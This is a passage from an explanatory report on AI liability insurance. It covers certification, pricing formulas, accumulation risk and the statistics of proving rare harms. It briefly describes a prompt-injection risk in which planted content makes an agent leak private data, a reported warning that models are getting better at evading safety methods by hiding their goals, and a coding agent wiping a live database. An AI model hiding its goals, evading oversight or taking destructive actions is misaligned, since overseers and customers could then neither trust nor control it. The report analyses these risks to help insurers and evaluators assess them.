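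ElevenLabs did not report how many of those tests its agents failed or how serious the failures were, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. AIUC and the insurers presumably saw the full results. The total also overstates how varied the tests were. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, writes in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many versions of the same attack. Failures on near-identical attacks tend to occur together, so a thousand versions of one attack provide much less information than a thousand different attacks.

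The terms of the policy are mostly unknown. In their announcements, ElevenLabs and AIUC credited "leading insurers" but did not name them, and gave no limit, premium or exclusions. Their only example of a covered loss was an agent giving a customer incorrect information. It is also unclear who holds the policy, because ElevenLabs described itself as the company that had gone live with it, but according to the press release, the policy can also cover agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy.

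Those customers can seek certificates of their own. ElevenLabs says that its built-in safeguards take them up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer certified a voice agent for property inquiries in four weeks. But if many customers rely on the same safeguards, a single flaw could lead all of them to file claims. Certifying each agent separately does not reduce this accumulation risk.

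### Writing the standard, running the tests and selling the policy

Zeltser's main criticism is that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by contrast, independent bodies accredit the firms that certify companies. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

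The applicant also controls much of the assessment. It chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which tools and data the assessment covers. If the maker of a coding agent left out database access, its certificate would provide no evidence about the risk of an accident like the one at PocketOS.

AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC itself. A rating agency has no such stake in the bonds it rates. But Mindgard reports that AIUC designs and prices policies for a partner and is not itself a licensed insurer. The partner pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may include a bonus if claims are low. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner. On a $100,000 policy with a 20% commission, for example, AIUC would earn $20,000. If the customer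 then had a $5 million claim, the partner would pay it and AIUC would keep its commission, though it might lose a bonus and, after enough bad years, the partner.

The founders' answer therefore depends heavily on the partner, which has millions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to check AIUC's tests. It also applies only to agents whose owners buy the insurance. Certificate holders don't have to buy it, and some may want only a certificate to show their own customers. If an agent is uninsured, AIUC bears no insurance losses when its tests are too easy, though a scandal could still damage its reputation.

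### What other insurers test

Munich Re has sold a different kind of cover, called aiSure, since 2018. An AI vendor guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. For example, a vendor might promise that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and owe its customers money if the figure drops to 90%. The main danger is model drift, in which a model gets worse as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. According to Leung and colleagues, Munich Re charges by volume, limits what it will pay on each guarantee and receives regular reports, which can reveal a cluster of failures early.

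Fraud-detection software is an unusually favourable case for technical evidence. It makes many thousands of decisions, and its owner eventually learns which were wrong. The insurer can therefore get the failure rate it needs from ordinary use, without guessing how closely a simulated attack resembles a real one.

Armilla covers model errors and failures by AI agents, and also sells a warranty that vendors can offer to buyers. It prices the warranty using, among other things, public catalogues of AI security threats, such as those from the nonprofits OWASP and MITRE. HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary that began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026, also draws on such catalogues. An underwriter can learn from a catalogue which attacks to ask about, but not how often they succeed. Testudo, which started underwriting in January 2026 with backing from Lloyd's, sells AI liability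 cover to mid-sized firms. Leung and colleagues report no testing requirement for this cover.

Newer entrants are trying other approaches. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, launched in October 2026 with $10 million in funding (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). It plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Live monitoring would produce evidence from real use, including near misses that never lead to a claim. But $10 million would not cover many large losses, so Harbor will need other insurers behind it if it wants big customers.

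Cowbell began selling a separate AI agent policy to small and medium-sized businesses in November. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) presents the policy as a response to the spread of Verisk's exclusions. Few businesses of that size could afford an outside audit and attack tests every three months, so their insurers will probably have to rely on cheaper evidence.

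### 55 threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market as of May 2026. They listed 55 threats, mostly from the OWASP and MITRE catalogues, and 26 insurance items: 14 that expressly cover AI, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people, with help from language models, coded each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and insurance item as affirmative cover, silent cover, exclusion or no public position.

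They found a public position on only 461 combinations. Of those, 53% were affirmative, 28% silent and 20% excluded. Of the 55 threats, AIUC's affirmative product covered 44, Armilla's 30, Testudo's 22 and Munich Re's aiSure 12.

These figures overstate how much cover exists. If a product page mentioned hallucination, the coders counted hallucination as covered, even though the contract might be narrower. Leung and colleagues therefore call the affirmative share an upper bound. They also read Verisk's exclusions cautiously, counting only three threats as excluded, compared with 39 for W. R. Berkley's. If they had read Verisk's wording as broadly as Berkley's, the affirmative share could have fallen to about 49%. Counting combinations also gives a product with a handful of customers the same weight as one with thousands.

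They then sorted the threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Expressly insured | Hallucination, copyright infringement, model drift, biased decisions |
| Silent cover | Employees' use of unapproved AI tools, attacks that run up a company's computing bill |
| Excluded | AI-generated drawings and code under some engineers' policies |
| Outside ordinary private insurance | False claims about a company's AI, agents with dangerous combinations of permissions, failure of a widely shared model |

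The last tier contains three different problems. One is false claims about AI, which are a familiar problem for insurers, who have always refused to pay for deliberate lies. Another is the set of dangerous permissions that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, sees content from strangers and can send messages out. An attacker can plant instructions in that content to make the agent leak the data. The remedy is to remove one of the three abilities, which an underwriter could require before offering cover. Leung and colleagues found no product that appeared to price this risk directly.

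They consider only the third problem new to insurance. That problem is dependence on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, its annual payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and the only danger is a fault in that model, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer would need far more money in reserve in the second.

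No product in the study covered this accumulated risk. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond first by lowering coverage limits for losses that stem from one AI provider, or by excluding them. Applicants could help by proving they can switch to another provider's model if the first fails. They would also need to test their product on the second model, since safeguards that work with one may not work with the other.

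AI insurance coverage also bears little relation to the incidents recorded so far. In a companion paper, most of the same researchers compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had caused no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may go unreported, because a model that slowly gets worse seldom makes the news. But the comparison suggests insurers have chosen what to cover partly by what they can measure.

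### Harms that existing policies leave out

None of the 55 threats is a mass-casualty event, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. The affirmative products mainly cover commercial losses, and an insurer with a $50 million limit has little reason to investigate how a model might kill thousands of people. AIUC-1 is a partial exception because it requires guardrails against catastrophic misuse, whether or not the policy would cover such a disaster. But an applicant can apparently meet that requirement with documents, while AIUC tests thoroughly for wrong answers and leaked data.

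In the prospectus for its share offering, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that catastrophe cover may not exist. The company would be among the first to need it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the warning that a single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to EconoTimes' paraphrase in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), insurers may also lack the expertise. More capital would solve the shortage of capacity, but solving the lack of expertise would require better evidence and people able to judge it.

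Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning about a worst-case AI disaster is weak evidence of how likely one is. Other disclosures are more concrete. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a maximum. Its insurance can therefore fall short on losses much smaller than those from a catastrophe.

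According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that the company's models are getting better at evading some safety methods, for instance by hiding their goals. The company may therefore find it harder to measure how well the models are aligned with its intentions, and an underwriter willing to cover a catastrophe would depend on those measurements.

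## How test results are turned into a premium

For most kinds of insurance, an underwriter can set a price without testing anything. Actuaries, the statisticians who work for insurers, look up how often similar customers have made claims and how much those claims cost. If 10,000 bakeries made 200 fire claims last year, averaging $60,000 each, the expected loss is $1,200 per bakery. The insurer then adds an amount for expenses, profit and the chance of a bad year.

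This method needs many claims and a future that resembles the past. The standard error of a claim rate, as a share of the rate, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of claims. It is about 7% for the bakeries but would be 50% with four claims. AI insurers have few claims, and many of those involve systems that nobody uses any more.

### The loss history so far

Businesses put AI second in an annual ranking of business risks by the insurer Allianz, yet AI doesn't make the top 20 in claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer's explanation that many AI losses are filed as cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' claims, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in them. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "just the tip of the iceberg".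 Policyholders often don't know AI was involved either, because employees use public AI tools without telling anyone.

Companies that know about their AI's failures have a reason not to disclose them. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, companies are in the best position to record these failures, but a record of harm can also lead to a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were awaiting the result. So the public record grows mostly without the companies' help. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1,618.

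The nearest thing to a loss history is a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). It finds that deepfakes and copyright claims lead the record, while deployers (businesses that use AI products built by others) barely appear in it. This is a problem for insurers because many of the new policies are for deployers. Deployers may rarely cause harm, or their victims may not have sued yet. Insurers also can't get a claim rate by dividing 249 by 713, because many lawsuits do not arise from a recorded incident. The two totals also don't show how many AI systems were running without trouble.

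Other counts are quite different. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, with MIT and Testudo, found more than 700 generative AI lawsuits in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of them and copyright claims 11.2%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The report concludes that deployers bear most of the risk, and it found that filings grew by 59% in one year and 137% in the next. At those rates, the three-year average is little more than half of the latest year's figure, so an insurer that based its premium on the average would charge too little from the first day of the policy.

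*Visible to the Court* (2026) compared recorded AI incidents with the opinions of US federal courts and found that their categories do not match. In about 40% of the disputes it examined, the documents described the technology only as AI, so an actuary could not tell whether the case concerned a chatbot, a hiring tool or a self-driving car.

Figures for the size of losses are even rarer. Testudo put the median damages in settled AI lawsuits at $4 million, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025). An insurer needs the mean, which can be much higher. If 99 suits settled for $4 million each and one settled for $1.5 billion, as Anthropic's copyright case did, the median would still be $4 million, but the mean would be about $19 million.

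Even a complete record of past claims would soon be out of date. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can finish alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 512 in three years. Claims from three years ago would mostly concern agents that could attempt only a tiny fraction of today's work. Armilla, which has an interest in promoting its own methods, also calls pricing from past claims inherently backward-looking.

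Past data can still help insurers estimate the cost of a loss. Trout and colleagues observe that a chatbot that copies a protected text, leaks data or gives bad financial advice creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so. They would use test results to estimate how often an agent will do these things, which is much harder to learn from past data.

### A formula for the premium

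Their schematic formula for a year's cover is

*Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

Suppose a company wants to insure an agent that handles 2 million customer conversations a year. The values below are invented.

| Term | Evidence for it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Costs of past incidents, with red teaming to find the worst case | $50,000 per incident |
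| Probability | Evaluations under expected conditions | 1 failure per 100,000 conversations |
| Exposure | Usage records | 2 million conversations a year |
| System factor | Permissions and safeguards | 0.8 |
| Sector factor | The industry in which the agent works | 1.2 |
| Accumulation loading | Estimates of losses that hit many customers at once | 1.25 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's own target | 10% |

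The insurer expects 20 failures a year, which would cost $1 million. The three factors multiply to 1.2, which raises this to $1.2 million. The insurer then divides by 0.9 to keep a tenth of the premium as profit, so the premium is about $1.33 million, or 67 cents per conversation. The formula has no separate term for expenses. If expenses took another 25% of the premium, the premium would be about $1.85 million.

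The probability comes from performance evaluations, Trout and colleagues' term for tests of a particular agent on the kind of work it will do for the customer. They distinguish these from benchmarks, standard tests that allow comparison between models but are too imprecise to price one deployment. Unlike an actuarial table, an evaluation measures the agent that the customer will run this year and can distinguish between two agents that share a model but have different safeguards. Such agents may fail at very different rates, but a premium based on an industry average would be the same for both.

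An evaluation is useful for pricing only if the test conversations resemble real ones. OpenAI's original single-prompt tests of GPT-4o would have given an insurer a failure rate of zero for self-harm instructions, far below the rate in longer conversations. Establishing a rate as low as one in 100,000 also takes a very large number of tests.

Evaluators count failures, but insurers pay only for the ones that lead to claims. An agent may give a caller the wrong refund policy, and the caller may never notice, or may complain and accept an apology. If only one failure in 20 led to a claim, the correct premium in the example would be about $67,000 instead of $1.33 million. Testing the agent can't measure that fraction, because it depends on customers, lawyers and the wording of the insurance policy, so an insurer has to take it from claims data or guess.

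Red teaming helps insurers estimate severity by showing how bad a failure can get. Testers might try to make the agent reveal its most sensitive data or approve an unauthorized payment. If they found that one failure in a thousand would cost $10 million, the average cost per incident would rise from $50,000 to about $60,000, and the premium would rise to about $1.6 million. In practice, they would learn that a $10 million loss is possible, but little about whether it occurs once in a thousand failures or once in a million. An insurer can therefore use the finding with more confidence to set the policy limit than to set the premium.

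Usage records are the simplest of the three. Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue, but a large firm may use an agent only to summarize internal documents. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get counts of calls to the model from its provider, much as some car insurers record how far and how fast a customer drives. Light users would then no longer subsidize heavy users through their premiums.

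The system factor lowers the premium for safeguards whose effect on losses is hard to measure. For instance, some defences against prompt injection offer firm guarantees by separating an agent's instructions from the data it reads, while others look for suspicious text and will miss an inventive enough attack. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less for systems that use the stronger kind. They point out that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and that nuclear insurers' prices vary by up to about 40% depending on what engineers find.

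An insurer should not count a safeguard twice. If the evaluators tested the agent with its safeguards on, the failure rate already reflects them, and a further 20% discount is a mistake. Without that discount, the premium in the example would be about $1.67 million. The sector factor can also lead to double counting if the $50,000 figure already comes from the customer's own industry.

Property insurance has long used factors like these. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies data to American insurers, scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to fight fires, based on criteria such as water supply, equipment and training. Insurers charge less where the score is higher. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents. But fire insurers can check their scores against more than a century of claims, while an AI insurer choosing a factor of 0.8 over 0.9 has almost nothing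 to check that choice against.

### Pricing from an agent's own records

An annual premium averages over everything the agent does. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing much smaller units. A trace is the log of an agent's messages and tool calls during one task, and they combine it with the task and the customer to form an "episode". The same command may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank's payment system, so a price based only on the model will be wrong for most customers. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, has six steps:

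1. The insurer defines a role for the agent, which fixes its kind of work and its permissions and makes one episode comparable with another.
2. Software sorts every action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money.
3. It scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly someone could trace a loss back to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other four, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.
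4. It blends the average score with the average of the worst actions to get one score for the trace.
5. It converts that score into the probability of a claim, and estimates the size of the loss from the score, the task and the customer's assets.
6. It applies the terms of the policy to find the expected claim.

The last step uses the formula

*L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]*

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* is a factor that discounts for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent, and *ρ* is the share the customer bears. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible (the amount the customer pays first), *C* is the policy limit, and *E* is the average over possible losses. Suppose a coding agent has a 2% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, *v* is 0.9, the customer bears 10%, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $150,000. The loss above the deductible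 is $190,000, which exceeds the limit, so the insurer counts $150,000. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $150,000, or $2,430. To set the premium, the insurer adds a percentage to this, plus a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of losses.

The same calculation can determine when a person should step in. A $300 review that cuts the chance of a loss from 2% to 0.5% saves about $1,820 in expected claims, so it is worth doing. Reviewing every deletion would waste time on harmless ones. For an accident like PocketOS's, deciding when to step in is the more valuable use of the method, because software that monitors the trace in real time could pause the agent before it wipes the database.

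Xu and colleagues first tried the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. A single price for each product missed the correct figure by an average of $17,700 per episode, compared with $569 for a price based on the trace. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. In a real market, the low-risk customers would leave, and the insurer would have to keep raising the price for those who stayed.

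They then assigned customer profiles to 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs. Accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium moves a loss from one party to another without preventing it. When the trace score also triggered reviews, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%, to about $3,100. This method sent 18.8% of episodes for review, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% to achieve the same protection.

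These are good results for a comparison of pricing rules, but they provide little evidence of what real claims would cost. No insurer has published a set of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with their own rules, using 31 public cases to set the dollar scale. Those rules use the same traces and customer details as the price that performed well. The $569 therefore measures how closely a price can match a simulated loss when it is based on most of the information used to calculate that loss. The 72% reduction also depends on an assumption about how much of a loss each review prevents.

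Xu and colleagues also asked experts to check 300 of the calculated labels, and the experts accepted 295 unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that this supports the way the rules classify losses but not the dollar amounts. An expert can agree that deleting a customer's live database is serious and irreversible without knowing whether it will lead to a claim of $50,000 or $5 million.

Two other tests better show how the method would perform in unfamiliar cases. In one, the researchers set prices using three types of customer and applied them to a fourth. The average error fell by more than 93% for coding, customer support and read-only work. The method was least accurate for financial customers, who had the largest losses and only 41 traces. For them, the error fell by 69%, from $6,080 to $1,890. The other test measured how well the trace score identified dangerous runs among 5,000 coding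 traces. The score ranked a dangerous run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 68% for a neural network trained on the sequences of actions. Xu and colleagues prefer their weaker score because a customer or a claims adjuster can see how it works.

The method is limited to agents with a defined role. A theorem supports this limit by showing how many past episodes an insurer needs before prices based on traces reliably beat a single price. That number grows with the number of features in the trace and, if nothing else changes, with the fourth power of the largest possible claim, so doubling the largest claim would multiply the history needed by 16. A general-purpose agent is a poor candidate because it has no fixed set of features, and so is an agent that could cause a catastrophe, because its largest possible claim is enormous.

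### Pricing each action before it happens

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) goes further and prices every consequential action before the agent takes it. The operator sets aside a reserve, a budget for possible losses. When the agent proposes an action, software calculates a "toll", a cautious estimate of how much worse the outcome could be than under a safe alternative specified in the contract. If the toll fits within the remaining reserve, the action goes ahead and uses up part of the reserve. If not, the software carries out the safe alternative or refers the decision to a person.

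For example, an agent with a reserve of $10,000 might propose to delete an old table. The $400 toll would reduce the reserve to $9,600. If the agent then proposes to wipe the live database, the $50,000 toll exceeds its reserve, so the software logs the request instead of executing it. Chen sorts actions into seven classes, each with its own alternative to execution.

| Class of action | Safe alternative |
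|---|---|
| Reading data, adding data, small payments | None needed: the action goes ahead without a toll |
| Changing existing data in a reversible way | Show what would change |
| Destroying data | Log the request |
| Large payments | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
| Commitments to outsiders, such as a legal filing | Pass the decision to a person |

The contract sets the threshold between small and large payments in advance, and a bigger reserve does not change it. Otherwise an operator could increase its reserve to have large refunds classed as small. Many small refunds can still add up to a large loss, and Chen's companion paper covers attempts to split an action into pieces.

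The "authority frontier" is a curve showing how much of the agent's consequential work the software permits at each level of reserve. Chen drew it for database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline service tasks. The reserve needed to permit half the work ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference. An underwriter could use such a curve to see how much more work a customer's agent would be permitted to do for each extra dollar at risk, which a single failure rate does not show.

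Chen also had three language models propose changes to a working database. The software prevented all losses at a low reserve, but this is a modest result because it refuses most consequential actions at that level. After a refusal, some models were more persistent than others in proposing further actions, so two models doing the same job under the same contract could need different reserves.

Chen's method limits an insurer's losses more firmly than trace-economic underwriting does. Xu and colleagues send an action for review when the expected saving justifies the cost, but many individually reasonable decisions could still add up to large losses in a year. Chen's reserve limits the total, at least if the tolls are accurate and every action passes through the software. At PocketOS, for example, a toll on the agent's usual tools would not have helped if the agent's access token let it send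 commands to Railway by another route.

### Shared faults and the limits of pooling

In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, more accurate prices did not keep the insurer solvent. Adding the heaviest charge for extreme losses raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. Selling more policies normally reduces the risk of insolvency, but it does not help when the insured systems share a fault.

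Xu and colleagues show why with a simple model. Each year there is a probability *q* that a shared fault appears and raises the average loss on every policy by an amount *Δ*. If individual losses otherwise vary independently, with variance *σ²*, the variance of the average loss across *N* policies is

*σ²/N + q(1 − q)Δ²*

As the insurer sells more policies, the part from independent losses shrinks towards zero, but the part from the shared fault stays the same. With a 1% chance of a fault and a difference of $1 million, the shared part equals 0.01 × 0.99 × ($1 million)², which gives a standard deviation of about $99,500 per policy. The table adds independent losses with a standard deviation of $100,000.

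| Policies sold | Standard deviation per policy, independent losses only | With the shared fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $141,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $99,500 |

The fault costs an average of $10,000 per policy per year. If the insurer holds the full $1 million in reserve and its investors want a 10% return, the reserve costs another $100,000 per policy per year, ten times the expected loss. The accumulation loading of 1.25 in the earlier example brings in $240,000 before the profit margin, which is enough to cover both. If the fault cost $5 million per policy, the insurer would need about $550,000.

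Spreading customers across several models helps somewhat. If customers are divided equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault, the standard deviation falls to about $57,400. Insurers cannot do much better, because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They may do worse if one attack works on all three models. The broker WTW says in a report, covered in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, that a single failure could also cause losses across several types of policy at once. An insurer might find that it has been covering the same fault under cyber, professional and directors' liability policies, with none of the three departments aware of the total.

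Lowering the policy limit works better. If the insurer caps payments for a shared fault so that the difference is $100,000 per policy, the standard deviation drops to about $9,950, but customers then bear the rest of the loss. Xu and colleagues think shared faults require limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support, no matter how well insurers price individual episodes.

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is probably still low, or manageable with exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly. They suggest that insurers record which models their customers depend on, and they recommend chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break one part of a system to see whether the damage spreads. Testers might, for instance, feed false data from one agent to the others that rely on it and count how many pass it on. Such tests, like the disaster exercise that Carpenter proposes,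 can improve an insurer's estimate of *Δ*. The value of *q* is harder to estimate, because an insurer that tests the safeguards of 1,000 agents has still tested only one model if all the agents are built on it.

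## What evaluations and safety cases can prove about rare harms

An insurer pricing a rare fault, or a jury deciding how dangerous an agent was, may have little evidence except tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the coding agent completes 1,000 maintenance jobs in a copy of a customer's system and wipes no databases. An agent that wipes a database in one job out of 1,000 on average would still pass this test 37% of the time.

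### The rule of three

If the agent fails in a share *p* of its jobs, and the jobs are independent, the chance of *n* clean jobs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

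*p ≈ 3/n*

By the rule of three, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For an agent that has completed 1,000 jobs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or about one job in 333.

Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 jobs takes 299,572 jobs without a failure, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000. Kaur examined eight widely used test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A perfect score on that suite would show only that the harm's rate is below one in 701.

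An insurer usually wants an estimate of the failure rate rather than an upper bound, and an estimate takes far more testing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate requires 10 million trials. The premium calculation in the previous section assumed the same rate, which meant 20 failures a year. Testing 1,000 conversations without a failure would rule out only rates above 6,000 failures a year.

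### How far a result should move a jury or an underwriter

The 95% in the rule of three is not the probability that the agent is safe, so a juror cannot compare it with the civil standard of proof. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, or odds better than one to one. To get from a test result to a probability, a juror needs a starting point and a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the result if one side is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other side is right. Then

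*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose PocketOS's expert thinks the agent wipes a database in one job out of 1,000, and the developer's expert says one in 2,000. The developer has 520 clean tests. That result is 0.77 times as likely under PocketOS's rate as under the developer's, a likelihood ratio of (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰. A juror who began at even odds should put the chance that PocketOS's expert is right at 44%. If other evidence had brought the juror to 60%, the clean tests would lower that only to 54%, and PocketOS would still prevail on that question. The developer would need about 810 clean tests to bring that juror below 50%, or about 4,400 if the juror had started at 90%.

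Kaur works through this comparison for several failure rates. The table converts the results into probabilities for a juror who starts at 50%.

| Rates in dispute | PocketOS's expert right, after 520 tests with no failures | After 520 tests with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% | 67% |

In the first row, even a test log with a failure supports the developer, because the higher rate would have produced about five failures. In the last row, the clean run is worthless as evidence. A single failure never more than doubles the odds here, because both experts agree that the agent sometimes fails. A failure would be much more damaging if the developer had claimed that the agent could not wipe a database at all.

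An underwriter doesn't need the evidence to meet a threshold and can adjust the price a little for each piece of it. If the failure rate was equally likely, before testing, to be one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the 520 clean tests lower the expected rate by about 4%, which would justify a similar discount.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can move the odds for a fixed testing budget. A clean run of *N* tests has a likelihood ratio of about *e* to the power −*Np*(1 − *r*), where *p* is the higher of the two rates in dispute and *r* is the lower rate divided by *p*. If the budget is 100,000 tests and the dispute is over whether the rate is one in a million or half that, the ratio is 0.95. A clean run, the best possible result, would then lower a juror's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 49%.

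Solving for *p* gives the rarest harm for which a clean run can be convincing:

*p_min ≈ −ln(τ) ÷ (N × (1 − r))*

*τ* is the likelihood ratio the decision-maker requires. With a budget of 100,000 tests and a lower rate that is half the higher one, *p_min* is about 1.4 in 100,000 if a clean run must at least halve the odds (*τ* = 0.5). No benchmark within that budget is enough for rarer harms. If the lower rate is zero and *τ* is 0.05, the formula reduces to the rule of three.

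The right value of *τ* depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, the regulator should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean tests for a harm rate of one in 100 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. A civil court treats mistakes against either side as roughly equally bad, so any shift past even odds is enough. A developer could therefore win a lawsuit with test results that were too weak to justify releasing the model.

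The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the boundary depends on several assumptions. The limit of 100,000 tests is a judgement about budgets, and for a developer that could afford a million, the boundary would be 1.4 in a million. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If a suite's prompts come in families of 25 near-identical ones, and the correlation between results within a family is only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

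The formula also assumes a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. A developer could count all attempts to delete data without permission, which would be more common than wiped databases and so easier to measure. But fewer such attempts are evidence of fewer wiped databases only if the two rise and fall together.

Skilled red teaming can provide stronger evidence of safety than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, as much as the 4,400 clean tests in the earlier example. If the attacks succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. To learn how often its attacks succeed against dangerous models, the team must try them on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely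 build such models but almost never report the result. An underwriter could ask laboratories for that result.

### Making rare failures common

A tester can estimate failure rates too low to measure directly by making failures more frequent and then correcting for the change. In importance sampling, the tester alters the model so that it fails more often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model fails in one run out of ten, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those failures, the original fails about once in 10,000 runs.

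*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate harmful-response rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also shows why asking each question only once is misleading. One version of Meta's Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests on a single try, but to 74% of them at least once when each was tried 10,000 times.

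In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, some as unlikely as one in a billion, and checked their estimates against independently calculated values. Once they had trained the altered model, they needed only 128 samples per estimate. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller of their two models, 95% of runs came within a factor of about 16 of the calculated value, on average. That is a wide margin of error for setting an insurance premium, but ordinary testing with 128 samples would almost certainly have found none of these events.

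However, the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate was for one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about the risk of a product with millions of users. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which an insurer or a plaintiff's expert would have to get from the developer.

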